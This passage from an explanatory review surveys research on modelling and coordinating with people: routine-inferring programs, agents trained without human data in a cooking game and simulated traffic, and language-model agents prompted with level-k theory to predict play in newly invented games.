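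Outside cooking and building games, too, a model can perform a task well and still predict people's choices poorly. *S1CogBench* (2026) tests decision models on psychology experiments. In one comparison, the openly available model that performed the tasks most accurately predicted people's choices worse than random guessing.

Low loss on recorded games and realistic scores do not show whether a model can predict how someone will respond to a machine's next move. In *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, Jiang and Wang (2026) audited 113 studies of models that represent other people or agents. Of the 106 whose main test they could classify, 40 measured success at a task and 32 measured prediction from recorded actions. Only two compared a model's forecast with how real people responded to an action chosen by the system or experimenter. Carroll and colleagues' study does not make this comparison,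 because its predictors used only the current state of the game and not the agent's proposed action. The audit also describes a tutoring study in which a model got better at predicting new learners, but the teaching policy chosen with it got worse.

### Short programs for people's routines

A player may also follow a routine without planning toward any goal. ROTE, the method in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, assumes that much everyday behavior works this way, such as when people wait for a green light and then cross. It does not need a reward function or a set of possible goals, but it relies on a language model's general knowledge of what routines look like.

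The language model first receives about 20 steps of someone's behavior and writes 30 short computer programs that might produce it. Each program $\lambda$ chooses one action in any situation. ROTE then weighs the programs with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\lambda \mid \text{history}) \propto P(\lambda)\prod_i P(a_i \mid o_i, \lambda)$$

Here $o_i$ is the situation at step $i$, $a_i$ is the action the person took, and $P(\lambda)$ is the probability the language model gave the program's text. People don't follow routines perfectly, so ROTE gives the program's chosen action a probability of $1-\varepsilon$ and divides $\varepsilon$ equally among the other actions. With six actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the person's action gets a probability of 0.9 if the program predicted it and 0.02 if it didn't. If two programs predict different actions at one step and one is correct, its odds against the other rise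 by a factor of 45. ROTE replaces programs that explain almost none of the behavior and predicts the next action by a weighted vote of the rest.

The study tested this in Construction, a game in which a single player moves around a grid of walls and colored blocks. Ten people acted out their own interpretations of ten routines, such as patrolling the edge of the grid or moving blocks to a corner. ROTE had to predict several actions ahead. With its best language model, it was right 30–33% of the time, depending on the version. Asking a language model directly for the next actions gave at most 18% accuracy, and AutoToM, an inverse-planning method that infers the player's goals and beliefs, gave at most 16%. Random guessing among six actions would give about 17%. A behavior clone was also significantly less accurate than ROTE.

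When predicting only the next action, ROTE was about as accurate as the 25 people who attempted the same task. ROTE did better on repetitive routines, such as going up when possible and otherwise down, but the people were much better at predicting players with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. The people had also seen three additional examples of each player's behavior that ROTE had not.

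The experiment favored ROTE because the researchers had asked the players to follow routines. The clone appears to have learned from scripted agents performing the same routines, not from people, so the comparison does not show how well a clone of human players would have done. AutoToM scored zero with two of the three language models. Random guessing would sometimes be right, so AutoToM probably failed to run properly with those models, which makes its result weak evidence against inverse planning.

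The test in new environments used a scripted agent, not people. ROTE observed the agent for 20 steps in one grid, then predicted its next ten actions in another, using the same programs with the same weights. It lost some accuracy but still did better than the other methods. A program can carry over to a new environment if it refers to the right features. "Follow the wall and turn right at each corner" works in any rectangular room, while "go right six times, then down four times" fits only one, though both may explain the first 20 steps equally well. ROTE prompts the language model for short, efficient programs, which may favor the more general kind. In the tests, versions of ROTE that produced shorter programs on average also predicted better.

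The scripted agents were short programs, so ROTE's main assumption was true of them. With its best language model and most accurate version, ROTE's success rate over several steps was 52% for the scripted agents but 33% for the human players. Requiring ROTE's programs to consist of a fixed set of states and transitions did little harm with scripted agents, but a looser format generally worked better for people. A person who moves to another room may also change their routine, for example by taking a shortcut that the first room did not have. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to record the same people performing the same task in both rooms.

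## Partners and drivers trained without human data

A machine that works beside people may not need an accurate model of them if it has trained with enough different partners, or in enough different places, that it may cope with whatever a person does. Its designers supply the rules of the task, a score and a source of variety, but no recordings of people, which makes the approach attractive for a new environment. Researchers have tried it in Carroll and colleagues' cooking game and in simulated traffic.

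### Partners at several levels of skill

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduced fictitious co-play, a method that aims to make an agent a better partner for people by training it with a much wider range of partners than copies of itself. First, 32 agents learn the game separately by self-play, each from different random starting weights. The researchers keep three copies of each: one from before training, one from the point where it reached half its final score, and one from the end. A new agent then trains with all 96 copies, and because they no longer learn, it has to adapt to them.

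Separately trained partners prepare the agent for different habits. For example, two cooks who meet head-on can pass on either side as long as their choices are compatible, and agents trained separately may settle on different sides. Copies of the partners saved earlier in training stand in for people who play badly.

Training with these weak partners greatly improved the agent's results. The agent trained with all 96 copies delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game when paired with a behavior clone of human players, compared with 4.7 for an agent trained with only the 32 finished copies. With an untrained partner, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0.

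In the main test, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with agents trained by different methods. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with a self-play agent or an agent trained with a model that imitated human players. Participants also preferred the fictitious co-play agent to the others. They seldom moved during the games, and ordinary self-play does not prepare an agent for such passive partners.

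The clone had little to learn from, so the result does not show that simulated partners are better than human data in general. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen, fewer than half as many as Carroll and colleagues, and used half of the data to train the clone. Human data also had a small role in developing the new method. The researchers used tests with simulated partners, including a second clone of human players, to help choose agents for the study with people.

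Strouse and colleagues point out that their method needs a known, fixed score. If the score does not match how people approach the task, the agent may be a poor partner. A more complex game might also require an unrealistically large number of training partners. Each agent learns to cook only in the kitchens where it trained, which is a serious limitation for a robot that has to work in a new building.

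### One partner in many kitchens

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), Jha, Carvalho and colleagues trained an agent that plays only with itself, and varied the kitchen layout from game to game instead of the partner.

The first test was a toy game that lasts 100 steps. Two players start on opposite sides of a small open grid with two green squares. They lose 1 point on every step and earn 3 points on each step when they occupy different green squares. Perfect partners reach the squares in three steps and then gain a net 2 points on each of the other 97, for a total of 191. That is 0.955 of the 200 points they would earn if they started on the squares.

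Ordinary self-play agents learn a fixed assignment, such as red going up and blue going down. If one agent has learned this and its new partner has learned the opposite, both go to the same square. Fictitious co-play can teach an agent to take whichever square its partner leaves free, but the agent fails once the squares move. When Jha and colleagues randomized the starting positions and the green squares, a fixed assignment was no longer useful. Their agent scored 0.931 with separately trained partners in an arrangement it had not seen in training.

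A harder version of the game added two pink squares, and the players had to choose the same color but different squares of that color, which gave them four ways to succeed instead of two. The agent's score with new partners fell to 0.404, still above the 0.251 for training with a population of partners and the 0.083 for ordinary self-play. Varying the surroundings seems to help less when the players have more to agree on.

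For the cooking game, the researchers wrote a generator that takes the walls of one of Carroll and colleagues' five kitchens and places the onions, pots, dishes and serving points at random. It can produce up to $1.16 \times 10^{17}$ kitchens. In 100 new kitchens, agents trained in a single kitchen scored zero with unfamiliar partners. This was true of agents trained with fictitious co-play and with E3T, a self-play method that makes the partner act partly at random and trains a network to predict its actions.

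Eighty people then played with the agents, half in Coordination Ring and half in Counter Circuit, another of the original kitchens. The fictitious co-play and E3T agents had trained in these kitchens, but the cross-environment agent had not. E3T scored highest. The cross-environment agent came close and scored significantly higher than fictitious co-play.

Participants nevertheless rated the cross-environment agent above E3T. They found it the best at adapting to them, the most enjoyable to work with and the least frustrating, and it collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent that follows its partner's lead will also follow a bad plan, which lowers the score. However, the significant difference in ratings was between E3T and a version of the cross-environment agent that had trained in the test kitchen for another 100 million steps.

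The test kitchens were also only partly new. The generator had excluded their exact arrangements of pots and ingredients from training, but had used their walls in many training kitchens. A kitchen with unfamiliar walls would be a stricter test.

*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent in 6,000 generated kitchens and made it practice most in those where it scored worst. Its training partners were earlier copies of itself. Twenty people then played with the agents in five unseen kitchens, ranging from easy to hard. The new method scored higher than three others in every kitchen except the hardest. One of the three was self-play in randomly chosen kitchens, which is close to Jha and colleagues' method, so the choice of practice kitchens seems to matter as well as their number. Neither study that tested agents with people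 included an agent trained with a clone of human players, so they show that an agent can work with people in a new kitchen without human data, but not whether human data would have helped.

### Unfamiliar situations or different conventions

An agent can fail with a new partner because the two follow different conventions, or because the partner leads it into situations it has never practiced. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a guessing game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button has two bulbs, one odd-numbered and one even-numbered, and the animal determines which one lights up. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. He only needs to know which animal odd and even numbers indicate, so he and Alice don't need a shared convention. But if Bob has trained only with an Alice who always presses the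 same button, he knows only two of the bulbs and may guess wrong when another one lights up.

To find out which kind of failure is common in the cooking game, the researchers trained ten agents by self-play and paired them with each other. They saved situations from these games and let each agent practice with itself from there. No agent learned alongside another, so they had no chance to develop shared conventions. The table gives average scores in the five original kitchens.

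| Kitchen | Self-play: with itself | Self-play: with others | Extra practice: with itself | Extra practice: with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Self-play agents already worked well with strangers in two of the five kitchens. In the other three, practice in unfamiliar situations greatly improved their scores with each other. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original game is unsuitable for testing cooperation with strangers, because agents can do well in it without solving any real coordination problem.

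The conclusion is somewhat too strong for Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, where gaps of 71 and 44 points remained. The practice also closely matched the test, since the saved situations came from games among the same ten agents. All the partners were agents, so the experiment can't show how often people's conventions cause failures.

Still, given this result, a high score with people in this game is good evidence that an agent can recover from odd situations, but weak evidence that it has learned anything about people in particular. Fictitious co-play's reliance on weak partners fits this explanation, because weak players create unusual situations. The result also makes it more plausible that Carroll and colleagues' agents benefited mainly from the randomness of the clones they trained with.

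Gessler and colleagues then designed six kitchens in which conventions matter. In the simplest, only one cook can see which soup the customer wants, and delivering the wrong one loses points. That cook can press a button that shows the recipe to the other, for a small penalty. Self-play agents instead develop a signal that carries no penalty, such as leaving a particular ingredient on the counter, which a stranger wouldn't understand. They scored 154 on average with themselves and −55 with each other. Practice in unfamiliar situations raised the score with strangers only to −17, and fictitious co-play raised it to 46. Fictitious co-play had the best score with strangers in four of the six kitchens, but it never scored above 46. Self-play agents scored at least 145 with themselves in every kitchen. A larger population of training partners might have helped fictitious co-play.

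### A billion kilometers of simulated traffic

Driving depends on conventions too, but many of them are written down. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained drivers without any recordings of people, using GIGAFLOW, a simulator they built at Apple. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on eight graphics processors. The researchers estimate that training costs less than $5 per million km, which puts a full run under $8,000.

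Up to 150 road users share each simulated world, and a single network controls them all. They travel between random points on eight artificial maps, which the simulator stretches and mirrors. The reward favors reaching the destination and keeping to the lane, and penalizes collisions, harsh movements and running red lights. Each road user has its own randomly chosen weights for many of these terms, so some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few are willing to drive against the traffic. Road users can't see each other's weights. This variety of driving styles has the same purpose as the different partners in fictitious co-play.

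One trained network did better than the best earlier method on each of three established benchmarks. On nuPlan, a set of 1,118 scenes from real cities, it scored 93.8, compared with 92.2 for the best specialist. The researchers attribute all 15 of its collisions there to faulty starting positions, noisy data or other road users. On Waymax, which uses Waymo's recordings, it collided in 0.43% of scenes, compared with 4.59% for a behavior clone.

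The other cars in these tests started where real cars had been, but a formula for keeping a safe distance then controlled their speed. They followed the center of a lane in nuPlan and the recorded driver's path in Waymax. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe the recorded scenes as driving among human drivers, but the tests show only that self-play can produce a driver that copes with orderly, rule-based traffic on real roads. They don't show whether it can cope with people.

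The network drove over 3 million km between incidents in simulated traffic made up entirely of cautious copies of itself. This, too, is weak evidence of how it would drive among people. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), researchers who hope to deploy such a system in Tartu worked toward reproducing the results with a different simulator and several changes to the training. Their drivers did not perform as well as GIGAFLOW's.

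### How realistic the traffic is

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge measures how closely simulated traffic resembles real traffic. A model receives 1.1 seconds of a recorded scene and simulates the next 8 seconds for everyone in it. The score is higher when the recorded speeds, distances, collisions and so on are likely according to the simulations. These are the results under the challenge's 2023 definitions:

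| Simulated traffic | Realism score |
|---|---|
| Everyone keeps the same velocity | 0.324 |
| Everyone stands still | 0.501 |
| GIGAFLOW | 0.619 |
| Best network trained on recordings | 0.659 |
| The recorded traffic itself | 0.722 |

GIGAFLOW scored higher than several networks trained on Waymo's recordings. But the challenge gives a lot of credit for staying on the road and not colliding, so even traffic that never moves scores 0.501. GIGAFLOW closed 53% of the gap between that score and the recorded traffic's score, and the best network closed 71%. GIGAFLOW scored the same as stationary traffic on collisions (0.947) but only 0.261 on speed, where most of the networks trained on recordings scored more than 0.4.

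GIGAFLOW's pedestrians are another weakness. For this challenge, the researchers replaced them with a simple rule that keeps people walking as they were and stops them before a collision. *SHRED* (2026) points out that GIGAFLOW uses the same equations to move cars, cyclists and pedestrians. SHRED also trains all three together, but gives each its own physics and rewards.

### Adding half an hour of human driving

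Researchers can also use a small amount of human data to keep self-play close to human behavior. Daphne Cornelisse and Eugene Vinitsky tried this for driving in 2024, but their slow simulator limited training to 140 million steps in 200 scenes. *SPACeR* (2025) used a large model of human driving to reward self-play agents for human-like behavior. That model was trained on the full Waymo dataset, so the approach is less suitable where data are scarce.

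Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how little data is enough. They train a behavior clone $\tau$ on a few recordings and then train a new policy $\pi$ by self-play, using 20 billion steps of experience. The driver gains a point for reaching its destination and loses one for a collision or for leaving the road. Training also minimizes a penalty for differing from the clone:

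$$\lambda\; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau \,\Vert\, \pi)\big]$$

The average is over situations that the new policy reaches, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the clone slows down at a junction with probability 0.9 and otherwise keeps going. If the new policy slows down half the time, the divergence is 0.37. If it slows down only 10% of the time, the divergence is 1.76. The new policy can still depart from the clone where doing so prevents enough crashes.

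The researchers compared the result with pure self-play and with SMART, a leading imitation model. Collisions in the table are those the tested car caused while everyone else's recorded movements played back around it.

| Training | Human driving data | Realism score | Collisions caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | None | 0.680 | 2.1% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 0.725 | 0.7% |
| SMART | 52 days | 0.755 | 1.6% |

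These realism scores aren't comparable with GIGAFLOW's 0.619, because even recorded traffic scored 0.722 under the 2023 definitions. In the table, adding half an hour of human driving closed 60% of the realism gap between self-play and SMART. More data did not raise the score further, possibly because the clone was not good enough. When SMART was trained on only 30 minutes of data, it caused collisions in 12.5% of scenes, so imitation alone needed far more data.

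The penalty also made drivers less hurried. Drivers trained with it took 64 steps on average to reach their destinations, compared with 38 for pure self-play drivers. According to the researchers, the drivers trained with the penalty also kept greater distances and gave way more at junctions.

Recorded cars can't react, however, so a car can learn to avoid them without learning to deal with drivers who do react. When Cornelisse and colleagues trained cars directly among replayed traffic, the cars caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of tests with that traffic, but in 0.8–1.2% of tests with copies of themselves. In the 200 most difficult scenes, the cars trained with the penalty caused collisions in 2.1–2.8% of cases. No people took part in any of these tests.

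Even the pure self-play drivers used some human data. Their training scenes took starting positions and destinations from real road users, which show where people were going but not how they drove. The test scenes came from the same dataset, so the study does not show whether half an hour of recorded driving from one city would help in another. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that penalties of this kind tie behavior to the recordings and keep self-play from exploring freely beyond them. In a new city, the penalty could also carry over driving habits from the old one.

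### What self-play cannot discover

Suppose that 90% of people in a town pass oncoming walkers on the right. Either side works equally well if everyone chooses the same one, so a self-play agent is as likely to settle on the left as on the right. An agent that has trained with both kinds of partner can wait to see which way someone moves and then adjust, so it will seldom bump into anyone. But before the person moves, it has no reason to think the right is more likely than the left, because neither the rules nor the score contains information about the local custom. Watching 20 people would almost certainly reveal the custom.

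Designers can add a convention if they know it. GIGAFLOW's drivers keep to the correct side because the maps give each lane a direction and the reward penalizes driving against it. Cornelisse and colleagues warn that without such reward terms, an agent may learn to reach its destination in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. No map records which driver usually waits at a narrow bridge, so a designer would have to find out from the people who use the bridge.

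Mistakes are a similar problem, because training removes whatever lowers the score. The people who crashed in Hong and colleagues' landing game did not allow enough for gravity, but an agent that practices by itself will learn to allow for it. Fictitious co-play brings mistakes back by keeping partly trained agents, but their mistakes differ from a person's. A beginner may understand the whole recipe and still forget to fetch a dish, while an untrained network presses buttons at random. Learning to work around the network's mistakes may help an agent work around the beginner's, since both leave soup sitting in the pot, but that does not make the network's next action a good prediction of the beginner's.

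Working well with people is different from predicting them. The cooking studies measured soups, collisions and ratings, but not whether an agent could predict a person's next action. In Cornelisse and colleagues' comparison, SMART was the most realistic model but caused more than twice as many collisions as the driver trained with 30 minutes of data.

A cautious car can make up for poor predictions by leaving more room, but that doesn't help in planning a railway or deciding whether to merge in front of someone. GIGAFLOW's driver was given the end of a recorded person's path as its goal, yet it ended up an average of 5.87 m from where that person had been at the same moment, compared with 2.26 m for a behavior clone. Cornelisse and colleagues' pure self-play drivers were off by only 2.4 m to the side but 13.3 m along the road, mainly because they drove much faster than people. An engineer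 who used one of them as a human model would get the route roughly right but expect the driver behind to arrive much sooner than a person would.

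## Human play in newly invented games

Someone who has just read the rules of a new game has had no practice, unlike an agent trained by self-play over millions of rounds, so predicting their first move requires a model of how people reason about unfamiliar rules. Researchers can test such models by inventing games, because no records of human play exist for them yet.

In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) gave a language model instructions based on an economic theory. They fitted the instructions to human choices in one game, then used the model to predict human choices in many newly invented games.

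### How many steps people think ahead

The human data came from the 11–20 money request game, which the economists Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein published in 2012. Each of two players asks for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives an extra 20 shekels.

Asking for 20 guarantees the most money. But someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 can get 39 by asking for 19, and someone who expects 19 can get 38 by asking for 18. Level-k theory describes people by how many of these steps they take. A level-0 player makes the obvious choice, 20. A level-1 player makes the best reply to a level-0 player, a level-2 player to a level-1 player, and so on. In this game, a level-k player asks for 20 − k shekels, so a request for 17 suggests three steps.

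Standard game theory instead predicts a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In this game's equilibrium, both players choose at random, with the probabilities in the first row of the table below. A player who asks for 17 then gets the bonus 15% of the time, when the other player asks for 18, and earns 17 + 0.15 × 20 = 20 shekels on average. Every other request from 15 to 20 also earns 20 on average, so neither player has a reason to change.

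| Request | 11–14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium (basic and cycle) | 0% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Students, basic version | 13% | 1% | 6% | 32% | 30% | 12% | 6% |
| Students, cycle version | 3% | 0% | 4% | 10% | 22% | 47% | 13% |
| Students, costless version | 8% | 4% | 4% | 9% | 21% | 40% | 15% |

Arad and Rubinstein's students played basic, cycle and costless versions of the game. In the cycle version, a player who asks for 20 also gets the bonus if the other asks for 11. In the costless version, every request below 20 pays 17, so going lower doesn't reduce the payment further. The basic and cycle versions have the same equilibrium, because nobody asks for 11 in it. Yet the most common request was 17 in the basic version and 19 in the cycle version.

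### From a theory to a set of prompts

Manning and Horton first gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4o only the rules of the basic game, and its request was 19 in 87% of 1,000 attempts. They then wrote ten prompts to make it play like different kinds of people. Eight described levels of reasoning, such as "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker." Another was an instruction to pick randomly among the lower numbers, and the last was a statement that the model was *Homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economic theory.

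After running each prompt 100 times, the researchers looked for the mixture of prompts that best matched the 108 students who had played the basic version:

$$\min_{w}\; d\Big(P,\; \sum_\theta w_\theta \hat P_\theta\Big)$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of the students' requests, $\hat P_\theta$ is the distribution that prompt $\theta$ produces, and $d$ measures the distance between two distributions. The weights $w_\theta$ can't be negative and must add up to 1. The prompt quoted above received 47% of the weight, and one that varied between levels 0 and 5 received 34%. The method fits only these weights to human data and does not fine-tune the language model on people's choices.

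The mixture reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its requests and the students' from 2.7 to 0.3. The researchers then had the same agents play the other two versions without changing the weights. The divergence was 0.28 in the cycle version, compared with 0.95 for the unprompted model, and 0.15 in the costless version, compared with 0.93.

The method keeps a mixture only if it also predicts people's choices in a game with different rules. This second step is essential because testing the mixture on other students who played the same game would be too easy. Suppose people dividing $20 with a stranger offer between $6 and $9. A prompt to offer a random amount in that range would predict the offers of any other group playing the same game, but it would make no sense with only $5 to divide. A prompt to be self-interested but fair could work for both amounts.

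### Prompts without a theory

To test whether the theory mattered, Manning and Horton repeated the procedure with three other sets of prompts. In one set, they told the model to be one of 20 historical figures. In another, they gave it one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types, and in the third, they told it always to pick a particular number.

The historical figures and personality types fitted even the basic game poorly, with divergences of 2.16 and 2.36. Most of these agents asked for 19, so no mixture of them could reproduce the spread of the students' requests. Among the historical figures, the procedure gave 89% of the weight to Julius Caesar. The fixed-number agents fitted the basic game perfectly, because the procedure could give each number the share of students who chose it. They repeated those shares in the other versions, like the cloned model in the station example. All three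 sets did worse than the unprompted model in both the cycle and costless versions.

These were weak baselines, since few people would expect a personality type to predict requests for shekels. A harder test would use sensible prompts from outside the theory, such as instructions to be cautious or to take a risk. Some of the improvement over the unprompted model may also come from extra reasoning, because the level-k agents wrote out their reasoning before choosing, while the unprompted model received only the rules. GPT-4o may also have learned from Arad and Rubinstein's published results during training.

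The last problem does not affect games that Manning and Horton invented themselves. They began with four games, and 955 people recruited online played them after passing a check. Three were versions of the original games with numbers from 1 to 10, points instead of shekels and a bonus of 10. In the fourth, players chose from 1 to 7. The researchers registered the design in advance and collected the agents' answers before the people's. The agents' choices diverged from people's by 53% to 73% less than the unprompted model's did.

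In the basic and cycle games, the agents also predicted the new players' choices better than the choices of Arad and Rubinstein's students did. The most common choice in the basic game was 8, while the students' most common request corresponds to 7. Manning and Horton found this difference somewhat surprising, because a given mix of level-k players would play both games the same way. The smaller bonus may explain it. A player who goes one number lower still gives up one point, but for a chance at only 10 extra points instead of 20. The results of the costless game fit this explanation. A player there loses 3 points by choosing any number below the top, and the most common choice was the top number.

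The advantage was smaller when people had to divide money. For these games, Manning and Horton started from a theory that people care about their own payoff, the total payoff and fairness. They gave each of three agents a rating from 1 to 10 for each concern, and used an algorithm to search for ratings that fitted six published games. The agents' predictions of the share of people choosing each option were off by an average of 20 percentage points in those games, compared with 42 for the unprompted model. In eight new games with 494 people, they were off by 20.6 points, compared with 25.9.

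### A random sample from 883,320 games

Results from a few games that researchers picked themselves are weak evidence about how people will play another game. Manning and Horton therefore defined a large family of games with six settings: the lowest number allowed, the highest number allowed, the size of the bonus, the rule for the guaranteed points, the rule for the bonus, and the gap between the players' numbers that some bonus rules require. For example, two players might choose numbers from 5 to 14, receive two points fewer than the number they chose, and each get 10 more if their numbers differ by exactly 4. Other rules reward players for choosing the same number, or numbers with an even sum. The paper reports 883,320 different games in the family, though the options it lists give 883,200.

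The researchers drew 1,500 games at random and recruited 4,500 people, each of whom played one game once. After exclusions, 4,249 people and 1,490 games remained, about three people per game. The agents used the weights fitted months earlier to the 108 students.

No simple formula for level-k reasoning works in all these games, because the obvious choice is not always the highest number. For example, if both players get a large bonus for choosing the lowest number, a level-0 player may start there. The language model has to infer from the rules what such a player would find obvious. Its main advantage over a conventional machine-learning model is that it can do this for a new bonus rule without retraining.

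The researchers compared the agents with two established theories. One was Nash equilibrium, with a standard procedure for choosing among equilibria when a game has several. (One game had 10,051.) The other was the cognitive hierarchy model, which Camerer, Ho and Chong published in 2004. In this model, level-0 players choose at random, and players at each higher level make the best reply to a mixture of all the lower levels. The share of players at level $k$ is

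$$f(k) = \frac{\tau^k e^{-\tau}}{k!}$$

With $\tau = 1.5$, a value that had worked well in earlier studies, 22% of players are at level 0, 33% at level 1 and 25% at level 2. In the 11–20 game, level-1 players ask for 19. A level-2 player expects 64% of lower-level players to ask for 19, so asking for 18 earns an average of 18 + 0.64 × 20 = 30.8 shekels. Players at levels 3 and 4 also ask for 18, because they still expect many requests for 19. The model therefore predicts that about 45% of people will ask for 18 and only 4% for 17, but 17 was the students' most common request.

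### How well the agents predicted people

For each choice a person made, the researchers took the ratio of the probabilities that the agents and the other model had given it. They averaged the logarithms of these ratios, so a choice to which the agents gave twice the other model's probability cancels one to which they gave half.

A model that gives zero probability to a choice someone makes gets an infinitely bad score. To prevent this, the researchers assumed that people follow each model 80% of the time and otherwise choose at random. They left the cognitive hierarchy model unchanged because it already includes random players. The table shows, for this assumption and three others, how many times as much probability the agents gave to people's choices.

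| Agents compared with | 5% random | 10% random | 20% random (main test) | 30% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted model | 1.95 | 1.74 | 1.54 | 1.41 |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 1.35 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.51 |
| Nash equilibrium | 2.52 | 1.85 | 1.38 | 1.18 |
| Equal probability for every number | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.22 | 1.24 |

The agents did better than every alternative under all four assumptions, but their advantage over Nash equilibrium depends heavily on how much random play the researchers assumed. The last row shows that, in the main test, giving every number the same probability worked better than the unprompted model or either established theory. The agents' advantage over the theories therefore partly reflects how poorly the theories did, and their advantage over equal probabilities was only 22%.

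Someone who needed a single best guess would have done better with either of the older theories than with the agents. The agents' top prediction was right 24% of the time, compared with 28% for the cognitive hierarchy model and 30% for Nash equilibrium. However, before the researchers added random play, Nash equilibrium gave zero probability to more than half of people's choices, while the agents did so for fewer than 6%. The agents scored better mainly because they rarely ruled out what people did, which would help a planner that has to allow for unlikely behavior.

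The comparison with the cognitive hierarchy model also gives the agents an advantage, because their weights came from people playing a game in the same family, while $\tau$ came from studies of other games. Estimating $\tau$ from the same 108 students would have been fairer. Manning and Horton added the cognitive hierarchy comparison at readers' suggestion, after registering the study.

### What random sampling guarantees

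Because the researchers drew the games at random, the average result in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the average across the whole family. The reasoning is similar to that behind the forecast ranges in the lottery study. With $n$ games, the standard error is $\sigma/\sqrt n$, where

$$\sigma^2 = \mathrm{Var}\big[\Lambda(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V_x}{m_x}\right]$$

$\Lambda(x)$ is the agents' average advantage in game $x$, $V_x$ measures how much that advantage varies from person to person, and $m_x$ is the number of people who played the game. Recruiting more people per game reduces only the second term, so it is usually better to test many games with a few people each. With 1,490 games, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 1.54 is about 1.48 to 1.59. The games don't have to resemble each other; if the agents had done very well in some and very badly in others, the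 interval would have been wider.

The guarantee applies to the average, not to any particular game. The unprompted model did at least as well as the agents in 28% of the games, though some of these results are probably due to chance because there were only about three people per game.

The average also depends on how often each kind of game is drawn. Because of a mistake in removing duplicates, the seven bonus rules that don't use a gap supplied about 60% of the sample, although they make up only about 30% of the family. Manning and Horton consider this unimportant because the agents did not do significantly worse than any alternative under any bonus rule. Correcting the proportions could therefore change the 1.54 but is unlikely to reverse the result.

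Sampling provides no guarantee for games outside the family, such as auctions or bargaining, or for people unlike those recruited online. It also provides none for later rounds, because everyone played once and could not learn from the result. Players would probably change their choices with repeated play, just as drivers who met the same robot car repeatedly learned to pass it.

A newer language model would need its own test, since it may interpret "level-2 thinker" differently from GPT-4o. Researchers could reuse the 4,249 recorded choices for this, but a model trained after those choices were published might have learned from them.

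### First moves on unfamiliar boards

People make only one decision in these number games. Board games require a series of moves, so a model also has to assume how far people look ahead. In *People use fast, goal-directed simulation to reason about novel games* (2024), Zhang, Collins and colleagues proposed that people judge a new game by imagining a few partial rounds, with almost no looking ahead. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025), Collins, Zhang and colleagues extended this idea to how people play, using 121 games and more than 1,000 participants.

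Almost all the games were new to the participants, but they were variants of tic-tac-toe, in which players take turns placing pieces on a grid. A player might need four in a row on a seven-by-seven board, or only diagonal rows might count. In some games, one player places two pieces on their first turn, and in others, the first to complete a row loses.

The researchers call their model the Intuitive Gamer. It considers each legal move by itself, without imagining the opponent's reply, and gives it a value

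$$V = 2^{n_1} + 2^{n_2} + 2^{1-\xi}$$

Here $n_1$ is the length of the line the move makes for the player, and $n_2$ is the length of the line the same move would have made for the opponent, minus 0.5 because people tend to favor attack over defense. The last term favors the center, with $\xi$ rising from 0 there to 1 in the corners. Moves that win the game or block a win get a slightly higher $n_1$ or $n_2$. The Boltzmann formula then turns the moves' values into probabilities, with $\beta = 1$.

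Suppose four in a row wins. A player can extend their own line to three or stop the opponent from making three, and both moves are equally far from the center. Without the center term, the first move scores $2^3 + 2^{-0.5} \approx 8.7$ and the second scores $2^0 + 2^{2.5} \approx 6.7$. The difference is about 2, so under the model, the first move is about eight times as likely as the second.

The model judges whether a game is fair by playing it against itself six times. If the first player wins three times, loses once and draws twice, the expected payoff is (3 − 1)/6, or about 0.33. The researchers chose six plays because that number best matched how much people's judgments varied. They left $\beta$ and the weights of the three terms at 1 instead of fitting them to human moves.

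### Comparison with stronger players

The researchers first asked 238 people to judge the likely results of games they had never played. They compared these judgments with those of a player that moves at random, the Intuitive Gamer, and two stronger players. Of the stronger two, the Expert Gamer looks about five moves ahead, and Monte Carlo tree search, a method behind many strong game-playing programs, tries thousands of possible continuations. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in one set of judgments that the other accounts for. The figure for optimal play covers only the 78 games whose correct payoff the researchers could estimate.

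| Player | Positions evaluated per move | $R^2$ with people's judgments | $R^2$ with optimal play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Intuitive Gamer | 57 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Expert Gamer | 31,418 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 523,297 | 0.60 | 0.89 |

The stronger players judged the games more accurately but predicted people's judgments less well. The Intuitive Gamer predicted those judgments about as well as any model could, since the judgments of one half of the participants predicted those of the other half with an $R^2$ of only 0.82.

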